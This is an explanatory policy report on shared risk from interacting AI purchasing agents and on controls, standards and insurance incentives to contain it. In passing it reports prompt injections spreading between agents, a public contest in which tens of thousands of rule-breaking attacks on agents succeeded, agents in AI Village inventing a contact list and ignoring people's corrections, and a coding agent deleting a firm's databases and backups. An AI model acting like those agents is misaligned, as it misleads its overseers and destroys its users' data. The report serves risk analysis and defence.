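Circuit breakers let an operator slow or isolate a whole group of agents when it sees warning signs, such as thousands of them switching supplier at once. Reid and colleagues recommend responses that escalate in steps. They also recommend keeping the triggers for protecting shared resources secret, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. A breaker could interrupt a buying spree even if no agent has made a mistake. No single deployer can install a breaker, and any benefit goes to everyone in the market.

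The best evidence on minimum controls comes from stock exchanges. During the flash crash of May 2010, an automatic safeguard in Chicago paused trading in a heavily traded share-index contract for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover. Five seconds was enough for programs that react in milliseconds, but a marketplace where agents also arrange lorries and deliveries might need a much longer pause.

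### The wire order again

In the invented case, a spending limit would have stopped the order before it left the screw supplier. If the supplier had no such limit, the rule of two would not help, because nobody attacked its agent. The order form arrives complete, with a quantity of 800, a unit of tonnes and a genuine buyer, so a filter that checks only the format would let it through. A filter that compares orders with the customer's history would catch it, since this order is a thousand times what the supplier meant to buy.

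If the mill has no such filter, its agent accepts the order and the mistake spreads. A rate limit would not stop a single order. A marketplace rule that large orders become final only the next morning would prevent most of the damage, provided the mill and the haulier wait before they commit anything. A circuit breaker might pause wire trading once the price jumps. That would save the furniture maker from overpaying, but it would also stop a bicycle factory from buying wire it legitimately needs that night. The log shows by morning where the mistake began, but by then the haulier's customers have gone elsewhere.

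| Control | Who can install it | Who benefits most | Effect on the wire order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Deployer | Other firms, in this case | Stops it at the source |
| Rule of two | Deployer | Deployer | None |
| Check against past orders | Mill or marketplace | The mill and firms after it | Stops it at the mill |
| Identity and logs | Deployer, then marketplace | Other firms | Helps to trace it afterwards |
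| Rate limit | Deployer or marketplace | Other firms | None |
| Failover | Deployer | Deployer | None |
| Circuit breaker | Marketplace | The whole market | Limits the price rise, stops honest trade |

Every control that acts after the spending limit lets more of the damage happen or puts more of the cost on bystanders.

### Four standards that could carry a minimum

These controls can be made compulsory only if they are defined precisely enough for an outsider to check them. Trout and colleagues compare four documents that might provide such definitions: ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization; the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), from NIST, the US government's standards institute; STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance; and AIUC-1, from Trout's employer.

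| | ISO 42001 | NIST AI RMF | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First issued | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Technical detail | Little | Moderate, all voluntary | Detailed | Detailed |
| Reliability tests | Required, no pass mark | Recommended, no pass mark | Required, no pass mark | Required, with pass marks, every quarter |
| Revision | Probably every five years | Every few years | Unknown | Every quarter |
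| Certificate | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

They differ, for example, in how they treat hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards, such as checks that an answer is based on a source, and certification requires passing outside tests. A supplement to NIST's framework identifies the problem and recommends safeguards. STAR for AI has only a general control for invalid output. ISO 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations and requires organisations to define their own verification methods.

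Revision speed matters because the technology changes quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that rate held for the five years between editions of ISO 42001, the length would double fifteen times. A vague standard goes out of date more slowly than a precise one, but only because it requires less.

This comparison favours AIUC-1 on testing and speed, but it comes from a paper whose lead author has a stake in the result. Other organisations confirm parts of it. Schellman, an auditing firm, says certification involves thousands of attack scenarios and quarterly tests of how the agent behaves. The Cloud Security Alliance also mentions quarterly testing, and lets firms on its STAR register display an AIUC-1 mark if they hold the certificate. But Schellman sells AIUC-1 audits, and the Alliance has a joint initiative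 with the standard's owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Schellman quotes a co-founder of that company, who describes the auditor's expertise as working alongside the company's own technical evaluations, so the tests may be less independent of the company than buyers would assume from the mark.

Reid and colleagues, who have no such stake, cite AIUC-1 as a source for several of the controls above, including logs of what each agent did, small sets of permissions and approved channels for agents' messages. This makes AIUC-1 the closest of the four to a ready-made minimum. But it has no controls for upstream cloud or model providers, so it omits some of the main common causes of failure. Trout and colleagues also don't credit any of the four with testing whether one firm's agent passes its failure to another's, which is what a minimum for interacting agents would most need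 to measure.

### When everyone's control fails at once

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers it was meant to protect. Falcon watches for intruders, and CrowdStrike regularly sends it files describing new threats. That morning's file required 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read memory outside its limits and crashed. Because Falcon ran in the innermost layer of Windows, the whole computer crashed too, and often crashed again at each restart. CrowdStrike's checks had passed the file because of a bug in the checking software.

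The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of Windows machines had crashed, but these included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

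The computers crashed because of the protection they shared, not because one passed the fault to another. Customers could choose to run an older version of the program as a precaution, but that setting didn't cover threat descriptions, which went to everyone at once, so the computers of customers who took this precaution crashed too.

A fault in a filter that every agent shared could block all messages. The outage might be shorter than one that stops machines from starting, because cloud software is usually quicker to repair. The filter could also miss a new attack, and firms would then keep trading without knowing that they were all exposed.

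Sharing a control can lower average losses but make the worst year worse. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 agents, an outbreak strikes once every ten years, reaches 58 per cent of them and costs $100,000 per affected agent, for an average of $5.8 million a year. A shared control then ends the outbreaks, but once in a hundred years a bad update stops all 1,000 agents at the same cost per agent. The average loss falls to $1 million a year, while the loss in the worst year rises from $58 million to $100 million. The firms running the agents should welcome the control, but an insurer that covers most of them has to hold more capital, because even slight correlation between losses undermines pooling.

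Circuit breakers can do harm even when they work as designed. China introduced one for its stock markets on 4 January 2016. A fall of 5 per cent in a leading share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent closed the markets for the day. The index hit both limits that day and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the breaker that night. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the breaker stopped trading, which made prices fall faster.

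False alarms are a more ordinary problem. A breaker that checks a marketplace every hour makes 8,760 checks a year. If one check in a thousand gives a false alarm, the breaker will halt healthy trade about nine times a year. Splitting the marketplace into ten groups, each with its own breaker, leads to about 88 false halts a year. The total disruption is about the same, but each halt affects only a tenth of the agents.

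### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to require a result and let each firm choose how to achieve it. Trout and colleagues compare this to measuring a car's stopping distance instead of checking whether it has brakes. Firms could then use different products, so a faulty update from one supplier would not affect them all. But somebody has to design the tests, run them and keep them current, and a business with only one agent may find a test more expensive than a filter. Small firms may all buy the cheapest product that passes, and so depend on the same supplier again. If the test omits a type of attack, developers also have little reason to defend against it, and every certified product may have the same gap.

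Staggered updates could have prevented most of the CrowdStrike crashes. If the faulty file had gone to 1 per cent of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped there. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for such files. Staging also delays protection, however. If a malicious instruction multiplies by 1.5 every hour, agents that wait six hours for a new filter face an outbreak about eleven times as large. Exempting urgent updates would bring back the original risk, because CrowdStrike's faulty file was one of the threat descriptions it sent out quickly without staging. Staging is also less likely to reveal a filter that misses attacks than one that crashes machines, because a filter that misses an attack appears to work normally in the first group too.

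Using several suppliers addresses both kinds of failure, as long as their products fail on different things. Suppose R is 1.5 without a filter, and a filter normally blocks 90 per cent of malicious messages. If every agent uses the same filter and an attacker finds a wording that gets past it, R returns to 1.5. If three suppliers each protect a third of the agents and the wording gets past only one supplier's filter, R is 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. But if the wording also gets past the other two filters half the time, R is 1 and the protection is almost gone.

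*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al.) describes a 2025 public contest in which people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Mistakes can also spread between agents. In an experiment called AI Village, one of four agents planning an event invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, although people kept telling them it wasn't real. Because the agents ran on models from more than one company, Reid and colleagues conclude that a diversity of models can limit such a failure without preventing it.

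Diversity also means that some firms use a worse filter. If the best filter blocks 90 per cent of malicious messages and its two rivals block 60 per cent, an even split among the three blocks 70 per cent on average. With an R of 1.5, the difference hardly matters, because either arrangement stops large outbreaks. With an R of 4, near the top of *AgentWorm*'s range, the best filter alone would lower R to 0.4, while the mixture would lower it only to 1.2. A limit on any supplier's share could therefore allow outbreaks that the best filter alone would have prevented.

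These problems are worst for controls that depend on a shared supplier and frequent updates. A limit on how much wire an agent may order needs neither, and each firm can write its own in a few lines of code. A mistake in one firm's limit doesn't change anyone else's. Such limits are the safest controls to make compulsory, and firms have little reason to adopt them on their own. Filters and circuit breakers may still be worth requiring where agents deal with one another a lot, but only with staged updates and a tested way to switch them off.

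## Why insurers might pay for protection that helps others

Suppose a control costs 10, saves the firm that installs it 6 and saves other firms 20. Together the firms would gain 16, but the firm paying for the control would lose 4, so it doesn't install it. An insurer that covers some of the other firms may have a reason to make up that loss.

An insurer that pays all the losses of this firm and a share m of the others saves 6 + 20m in claims if the firm installs the control. The control costs 10, so the insurer gains by paying for it if m exceeds 20 per cent. The threshold is the same if this firm has no insurance. The firm then keeps the saving of 6 itself and needs another 4 to cover the cost, and the insurer gains by contributing that 4 if it saves more than 4 on the other firms' claims, which are reduced by 20m.

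Insurers that each cover less than 20 per cent of the other firms have to share the cost of the control. If twenty insurers each cover 5 per cent, each saves 1 when the uninsured firm installs the control, which costs 4, so none would pay for it alone. If all twenty split the cost, each pays 0.2 and saves 1. But an insurer that drops out still saves 1 and pays nothing. Once only three remain, each would have to pay 1.33 to save 1, so the scheme collapses.

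An insurer's incentive to pay for shared protection depends on how many of the firms that a particular failure could reach are its customers. An insurer with 5 per cent of the national market might cover 40 per cent of the sellers on one marketplace. A marketplace could also buy a single policy for all its members, which would give one insurer a reason to take every member's losses into account.

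But real policies cover only part of a loss. If insurers pay a fraction f of the other firms' losses, an insurer saves 20 × m × f, and the share it needs rises to 0.2/f.

| Part of the other firms' losses that policies pay | Share of those firms the insurer must cover |
|---|---|
| All | 20% |
| Half | 40% |
| 28% | 71% |
| Less than 20% | No share is enough |

The 28 per cent comes from Trout and colleagues, who report that insurance covers that share of the losses in the average cyber breach at an insured business. Counting uninsured businesses too, they estimate that insurers pay between 1 and 10 per cent of all cyber losses. At 10 per cent, all the insurers acting together would save only 2, half of the missing 4. Even 10 per cent may be too high, because Trout and colleagues also put premiums at $16 billion and total cyber losses in the tens of trillions of dollars. If both figures are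 for one year, insurers pay less than 0.2 per cent of losses.

Competition can also take away the insurer's saving. Suppose the 20 is spread over five years, and after one year rivals force the insurer to pass its lower claims on to customers. The insurer then keeps 4m, so even an insurer that covered every firm would only break even on a subsidy of 4. Nor can it win customers by cutting prices, because its rivals' customers are safer too, so those rivals can match its price cuts.

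Insurers may not want total losses to fall. If an insurer earns 5 per cent on $100 million of premiums, and losses and premiums both halve, it earns half as much unless it sells more policies. Trout and colleagues expect lower prices to bring in enough new customers to make up for this. That is plausible for AI, where many firms have no suitable cover, but less so for a line of insurance that nearly everyone already buys.

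### If firms had to pay for the damage

Nobody would need to subsidise the control if courts made firms pay for enough of the harm they cause others. A firm liable for a share L of the others' losses would save 6 + 20L by installing the control, so it would buy it once L exceeded 20 per cent. If the firm had liability insurance, the same calculation would apply to its insurer, which could charge a higher premium if the firm did not install the control.

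American factories are a possible example. Laws made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also changed a great deal in that period, so the decline can't all be credited to insurers, but the laws had given them a financial reason to prevent injuries because they paid the claims.

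Liability for AI agents is weaker because courts in England and the United States often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, where nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. In the invented case, the haulier might therefore have no claim for its lost customers. If so, the screw supplier's liability insurer would save nothing by insisting on the ten-tonne rule.

Contracts weaken liability further. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit the company's liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. Under this cap, a customer that pays $20,000 a year and loses $2 million could recover at most 1 per cent. CSIS concludes that much of the remaining loss falls on small deployers and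 on consumers, who have neither insurance nor a contract to rely on. Insurers save no money by preventing these losses if nobody can claim for them.

A liability insurer may also find it cheaper to pay for lawyers than for safety measures. Trout concedes that some cyber insurers have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked firm, because the findings could be used as evidence of negligence. This makes the firm harder to sue without making it any safer. Trout sees no real remedy except laws that require disclosure and make clear who is liable.

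### Cars, operating theatres and reactors

Trout and colleagues cite three dangerous activities that they say insurers helped make safer. All three did become safer, but it is less clear how much insurers contributed, or whether they were paying for protection that helped others.

American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. It crash-tests cars, publishes safety ratings, and studies which designs protect people. The risk of death or serious injury in a rollover is 27 per cent lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of this to design changes that the ratings prompted. But they also describe a cycle in which better designs let the government raise its standards, after which the Institute made its ratings stricter again, so the effects of the ratings and the law are hard to separate.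 They cite a 90 per cent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but the Institute existed for only the last four decades of that period.

The Institute avoids free riding by having its members share the cost of research that none would fund alone. It doesn't subsidise safer cars, but buyers willingly pay for them because a stronger roof protects the people under it. A rating for how well an AI agent resists malicious messages might help sell agents in the same way, but a rating for how rarely an agent sends out bad orders would matter more to the firms that receive them than to the firm choosing the agent.

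Malpractice insurers let the Closed Claims Project, run with the American Society of Anesthesiologists, study confidential records of settled anaesthesia claims. The project looked for what had gone wrong and turned its findings into recommended practice. Insurers gave discounts of 15 to 25 per cent to anaesthetists who followed the recommendations. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56 to 32 per cent.

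The project began in the mid-1980s, when that decline was already under way and hospitals were also adopting monitors that warn of falling oxygen. The share of severe claims could also have fallen simply because patients made more claims for minor injuries. Still, insurers' files contained details that no single hospital could have collected, and Trout and colleagues report that premiums fell even though the average payment rose.

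However, the anaesthetists' insurers were paying to reduce their own claims, not to protect strangers. A doctor who injures a patient is liable, so the insurer that gives the discount also saves the cost of the claim. In the terms of the example, L was high. The case supports pooling claims data about AI agents, but it gives little evidence about whether an insurer would pay for one firm's filter to protect another insurer's customers.

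Nuclear power comes closer. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which accredits training, sends experts from one plant to inspect another and shares incident reports. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, gives better-run plants a discount. Serious incidents have since become much rarer, and nuclear insurers now keep more of the risk themselves instead of passing it to reinsurers.

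Every operator had reason to care about safety at the others' plants, because another accident could turn the public against all of them. Since the operators also own the insurer, few outsiders could free-ride on its work, which put it in much the same position as an insurer with m close to 100 per cent. But the federal regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and core melts are so rare that we can't tell from their absence which measure prevented them.

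The arrangement also suited a small group. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, and a few inspectors can visit them all. But businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. A mutual could plausibly cover the handful of foundation model providers, as Trout suggests, but it could hardly inspect every business that uses an AI purchasing agent.

Insurers also priced the risk of nuclear accidents well before they had much data. In the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, or once every four years for a hundred reactors. A government report estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years, or one every two centuries for the same number of reactors. The insurers' estimate proved to be the right order of magnitude. This is encouraging for insurers who have to price a new risk, though a good estimate of how often accidents happen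 doesn't reduce their frequency.

### The cyber record

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, but its record is the most mixed. The first policies appeared in the late 1990s. For two decades insurers mostly kept their claims data to themselves, which Trout and colleagues attribute more to rivalry than to antitrust law. Insurers also used different definitions and struggled to agree on which safeguards to require.

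Competition can discourage insurers from requiring safeguards, as it did with multi-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Insurers had good reason to require it, because it is well understood and mainly protects the firm that uses it. But when insurers compete hard for customers (a soft market), one that insists on a safeguard may lose customers to one that doesn't. Insurers came to require multi-factor authentication widely only around 2020 and 2021, when losses from ransomware, which locks a firm's files until the firm pays, pushed prices up sharply and customers had fewer alternatives. Trout and colleagues think an earlier requirement might have limited those losses.

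In 2021, when cyber insurance was more than twenty years old, major insurers also founded CyberAcuView, which combines its members' data and shares the analysis with them.

If insurers required a control that protects its own buyer only after a wave of losses, they will probably be even slower to require one that mostly protects other people. Trout and colleagues draw a similar lesson, and want reinsurers and oversight bodies to hold insurers to minimum requirements when competition is fierce. They also argue that AI changes too fast for old claims data to be worth keeping private. This rapid change might make insurers more willing to share the data, but it also makes the data less useful.

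Insurers began to require the control during the ransomware years, but it is unclear how many losses the requirement prevented. Attackers changed their methods at the same time, and firms that had just watched competitors shut down might have tightened security anyway. A better test would compare similar firms whose insurers introduced the requirement at different times. For AI agents, the test would also have to count losses at the firms' trading partners.

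### How insurance can weaken protection

Insurance can also make firms less careful, because someone else pays for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a control costs only 5, and again saves its buyer 6 and others 20. An uninsured firm would buy it. If the firm then buys full insurance at a premium that doesn't depend on the control, keeping the control no longer saves it anything. Once the firm drops the control, the other firms lose 20, although they weren't party to the insurance contract.

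Insurers usually leave some of the loss with the policyholder, but here a discount for firms with the control works better, provided the insurer can check that they have it. If the policy pays 80 per cent of the firm's losses, the firm saves only 1.2 by keeping a control that costs 5. It would have to bear more than five-sixths of its own losses before the control was worth buying, which would leave it with very little insurance.

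Insurers have difficulty checking how well firms control their AI agents. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market, and CSIS quotes its finding that most of the answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". Underwriters often didn't know whether a customer used AI. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) proposes that insurers base prices on how much authority a firm gives its agent, which actions need approval and which systems the agent can change. Those criteria are sensible, but a firm can raise its agent's spending limit the day after it signs the policy. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to monitor controls during the year and pay claims only if the firm has kept up good practice.

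Insurance may not make a network more secure, even if insurers can check their customers' security perfectly. In *Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security* (2010), Shetty and colleagues modelled a network in which each user's risk depends partly on everyone else's security. In most cases, no insurance market could survive if insurers couldn't observe their customers' security. When insurers could observe and enforce it at no cost, customers were better off, but the network was usually less secure than without insurance.

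Insurance can lead a firm to drop a control that also protects its neighbours. Suppose a control costs 10 and reduces a firm's expected losses by 8. An uninsured firm may still buy it, because a single bad year could bankrupt the firm and it would pay up to 12 to reduce that risk. Full insurance removes the risk of bankruptcy. The fair premium discount for having the control is 8, so the insured firm saves 2 by going without it. The firm has deceived no one and is better off, but its neighbours lose whatever protection the control gave them.

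*Economic Incentives to Increase Security in the Internet* (2009), by Lelarge and Bolot, reaches the more hopeful conclusion that insurance can push firms to protect themselves if insurers can charge more to those that don't. In the example, a discount of more than 10 would lead the firm to restore the control. But that is more than the fair discount, so a rival insurer could win the unprotected firm's business by offering it cover at the fair price. The result therefore depends on the insurer having few competitors, or on something that stops rivals from undercutting it.

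### Insurers as private regulators

Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University, the best-known sceptics, conclude in a 2025 study that CSIS summarises that cyber insurance largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and coverage, required little of policyholders and seldom enforced those requirements. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks.

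The market-share argument also applies to ransoms. Suppose paying a ransom saves an insurer 5 compared with rebuilding the victim's systems, but finances attacks that cost other firms 20. An insurer that covers less than a quarter of those losses gains by paying, even though the payment leaves the market as a whole worse off.

Trout wrote his reply to Schwarcz and Wolff in January 2026 and says he finished the underlying research before he joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. He accepts that moral hazard is real but argues that insurance can still reduce harm where firms already take too little care. He thinks AI developers do, because they are racing each other and a bankrupt company can't pay for a catastrophe. An insurer with capital at stake might restrain them.

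He also argues that insurers can help without judging each customer accurately, because a premium that rises with a firm's AI use gives the firm a reason to use less. This is true, but the benefit is limited. A firm that pays by the number of orders its agent places would pay the same with or without the ten-tonne rule, and the premium would discourage careful orders as much as careless ones.

The two sides also differ over how well insurers can see what their customers do. Trout points out that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain controls. CSIS holds that insurers never acquired tools for seeing inside their customers' defences. Both can be partly right, because an outside scan can find an unpatched server but not a poor internal procedure. It would also miss an AI agent's spending limit, which is an internal setting. Cloud providers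 can give insurers a view of a customer's internal systems if the customer agrees.

The sceptics' account better fits cyber insurance's first two decades, while Trout's better fits the years since the ransomware surge. Both sides want governments to make firms disclose more about what goes wrong. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised reports of AI incidents without waiting for insurers to collect the data. That seems wise, given that insurers kept their cyber data to themselves for twenty years.

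### What insurers cover at the end of 2026

The argument so far depends on insurers paying for the losses AI agents cause. They now do so mainly by accident, under policies that don't mention AI (known as "silent cover"), and many are trying to end this cover.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for much of the American market, introduced forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, the ordinary cover for harm to others. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI, while CG 40 48 leaves physical harm covered, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains. By the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Regulators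 have approved more than 80 per cent of requests.

A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion, but some insurers may never do so. AIG, one of the largest American insurers, says it has no current plans to use one. But in July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions specifically for AI agents.

Cyber insurers, by contrast, are adding cover for AI. Insurance Journal's *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements* (2026) reports that on 2 December the cyber insurer Coalition announced that it was adding express AI cover to its policies. CFC, a British insurer, added AI to its intellectual property policy in September, according to McGee's *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (2026). The American insurer Cowbell plans to sell smaller firms a separate AI policy from January 2027. That policy may pay when an agent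 exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Such a policy might well pay the screw supplier's cancellation fee. The furniture maker would probably get nothing from it, because its own agent did none of those things.

Limits on AI cover are small by the standards of large companies. Armilla AI (2026), which sells AI liability cover backed by Lloyd's, raised its maximum to $25 million per organisation in January, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. AI cover added to an existing policy may have its own, much lower limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a firm with $5 million of cyber cover that would receive only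 $500,000 for an AI claim.

Some losses caused by AI agents may fall outside all existing insurance policies. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted the firm's main databases and their backups in nine seconds. Cyber policies are usually written for break-ins by intruders, but this agent was using valid credentials. Mondaq raises the same doubt about the Hugging Face attack, since it is unclear whether existing policy wording covers what an agent does on its own initiative.

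Insurers are most wary of linked losses. According to Infosecurity Magazine, some already refuse to cover any event in which one AI failure affects many customers, a broader exclusion than one limited to outages at model providers.

### Excluding a loss or preventing it

An insurer that excludes a loss has much less reason to prevent it. In the first example, the insurer's interest in the other firms was 20m. If its policies exclude linked losses, that interest falls to zero whatever its market share, and the shortfall of 4 remains. The firms that suffer the losses still have a reason to protect themselves, but not one another.

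How much this matters depends on how the exclusion is worded. An exclusion for failures at model providers concerns a common cause that deployers' own controls could do little to prevent. An exclusion for any AI failure that hits many customers is more damaging, because it would also rule out cover for contagion from one firm's agent to another's. Trout and colleagues say that insurers have yet to work out how policies should treat losses that emerge from agents' interactions.

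Insurers can't always enforce exclusions. An insurer may have to prove that the fault began in the provider's model rather than the customer's setup, which is often impossible without detailed logs. If insurers expect courts to make them pay 30 per cent of the losses they meant to exclude, they still have some financial incentive to support prevention, but an insurer would need to cover 67 per cent of the other firms before a subsidy became profitable. Better logs would weaken that incentive by making exclusions easier to enforce.

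The market-share argument conflicts with accumulation risk. Prevention pays only if an insurer covers a large share of a connected group, but that concentration means one outbreak could bankrupt it. A prudent insurer would spread its customers across many marketplaces and model providers, which makes it safer but leaves it with less to gain from preventing an outbreak in any one of them.

Reinsurers might have more reason to pay for prevention, because they bear part of many insurers' losses. An insurer that passes half its losses to a reinsurer also passes on half the benefit of prevention, so it would need to cover 40 per cent of the other firms, instead of 20, to break even. But a reinsurer that takes half the losses of insurers covering 60 per cent of the firms bears 30 per cent of the firms' losses. It saves 6 by paying the missing 4, even if none of those insurers would gain by paying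 alone.

That works only if the reinsurer covers linked losses, but Trout and colleagues advise reinsurers to require exclusions for accumulation risk. They describe exclusions and low limits as a reasonable start for a new market and say insurers should drop them as they learn to model and control the danger. Until insurers or reinsurers cover linked losses, though, they have little reason to pay for the controls that would make those losses safe to cover.

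## How insurers and regulators could set controls together

A single insurer often gains too little from controls that protect other insurers' customers. American fire insurers had a similar problem in the 1890s, when electricity introduced a new cause of fire in buildings, and they responded by funding institutions that served them all. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to test electrical and fire safety equipment. Two years later, fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes model codes for buildings.

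Neither UL nor NFPA had legal power. Insurers, retailers and wholesale buyers came to look for UL's mark voluntarily, and NFPA's codes become law only where a state or local government adopts them. CSIS reports that most governments adopt them because insurers grade how rigorously each community enforces its codes and base their prices on that grade.

The Insurance Services Office, which also drafted the AI exclusions, runs two of these grading schedules. One, based on a schedule from 1915, scores a community out of 105.5 points for its emergency communications, fire department and water supply. The other uses more than 1,200 data points to score how well a community adopts and enforces building codes. Insurers charge lower premiums for properties in towns with better fire scores. Because the whole town gets one score, residents share the reward for protection they buy together, such as a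 new fire engine. Insurers could grade a marketplace for AI agents in the same way, so that every seller on it would benefit from a good circuit breaker.

Trout and colleagues argue that these schedules work, and cite an estimate that up-to-date building codes save $11 for every $1 they cost. But that estimate covers the savings from the codes, not how many towns adopted or enforced them because of insurers' grades.

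### One requirement from test to law

The arc-fault circuit interrupter shows how a safeguard passes through this system. Electricity can jump across a gap in damaged wiring, for example where a nail has pierced a cable. The heat from this arc can start a fire even when the arc draws too little current to trip an ordinary circuit breaker. The interrupter detects the arc's pattern and cuts the power.

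UL investigated the technology in 1995 and in late 1996 began work on UL 1699, a standard for what the device had to do. NFPA decided where builders had to install it. The 1999 edition of its National Electrical Code required the devices in bedroom circuits in new homes from 2002. The requirement became binding when state and local governments adopted that edition, though some removed or narrowed it. Where it became law, local inspectors checked new houses for the device.

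Government engineers estimated that these interrupters could prevent half or more of electrical fires. According to Trout and colleagues, American home fires involving electrical failure fell by roughly 27 per cent, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The interrupters can't explain the whole drop, because the rule applied mainly to new homes, and old wiring stays in use for decades.

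Seven years passed between UL's investigation and the first compulsory installations. ChatGPT is about four years old, so insurers and regulators would have to introduce minimum controls for AI agents much faster.

### Who would do what for AI agents

Fire safety works because different organisations do different jobs. AI agents have candidates for most of the same jobs, but each has a gap.

| Task | Who does it for fire | Who could do it for AI agents | Main gap |
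|---|---|---|---|
| Write the minimum | UL and NFPA | A standards body that governments recognise | No established test of whether failures pass between firms |
| Check it | Test laboratories and local inspectors | Accredited auditors | The firm under audit usually pays the auditor |
| Enforce it | Local governments and insurers | Marketplaces, insurers and regulators | Many policies exclude the losses in question |
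| Reach uninsured deployers | Local governments, through building permits | Marketplaces and lawmakers | Nobody controls entry to the open web |
| Update it | NFPA, every three years for the electrical code | The standards body, every few months | A law may name an old edition |

An insurer can enforce a minimum only on its own customers, whereas a marketplace can enforce one on every member, insured or not. In the screw supplier's case, the trading platform would have been the best place to enforce one, because it carried the order and could have held it until a human signed. A building permit works similarly, since an owner needs one even if the house will not be insured.

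For the first task, Trout and colleagues want insurers to fund a research body modelled on the institute that crash-tests cars. It would study systemic risk and develop shared protocols for agents. They also advise insurers to choose a standard that agrees with NIST's framework, because American courts tend to prefer free, public documents from a government body.

### Standards that governments recognise

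A government can recognise a private standard without making it compulsory. It can mention the standard in official guidance, buy only from certified suppliers, or give certified firms some protection in court. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments consider the first two, to encourage private governance and reduce legal uncertainty.

Legal protection is riskier. American courts often judge negligence by the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. If a control costs 10 and would save other firms 20 on average, leaving it out looks negligent. But if the law gives certified firms immunity and the standard doesn't require that control, a firm that would have installed it to avoid lawsuits no longer has a reason to, which leaves other firms less safe.

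Under a weaker form of protection, the injured party can still argue that a certified firm was careless. Trout and colleagues expect that, without special legislation, a certificate will almost never settle a negligence case, but the records behind it could help a careful firm defend itself.

### Incident and exposure reports

Incident reports can supply the evidence for a minimum control. Trout and colleagues list what a shared database should record, including the type of system, the harm, the estimated loss, the organisations involved and any known root cause. Each report would also have to identify the agent whose output the failing agent had acted on, so that insurers and regulators could measure how failures spread.

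Incomplete reporting would make failures seem less contagious than they are. Suppose each failed agent passes its failure to 0.6 others on average (R = 0.6), and firms report a random half of all failures. If the database records a link between two failures only when both are reported, it will contain half the failures but only a quarter of the links, so R will appear to be 0.3.

Voluntary reporting can still work well in some fields. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System protects the identity of people who report, and CSIS wants a similar database for AI at NIST, as do Trout and colleagues. Trout and colleagues also want compulsory reports of severe incidents, since developers are unlikely to volunteer a near miss that could damage their reputation. Neither kind of report will capture a failure that nobody notices, and an agent can appear to work normally while it produces plausible but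 wrong results.

A database is also too slow to stop an outbreak. Stopping one requires a warning channel, so that a firm that discovers a malicious instruction can alert the others within minutes. The US government has recommended a centre for sharing information about AI threats, but Trout and colleagues report that the plan seems to have stalled. The centre would also serve only critical infrastructure, such as power and water.

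Exposure reports cover losses that haven't happened yet. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which is made up of US state insurance regulators, already collects figures on cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues propose that it ask insurers for the same figures on AI, such as the number of policies, the premiums and the share of premiums paid out in claims.

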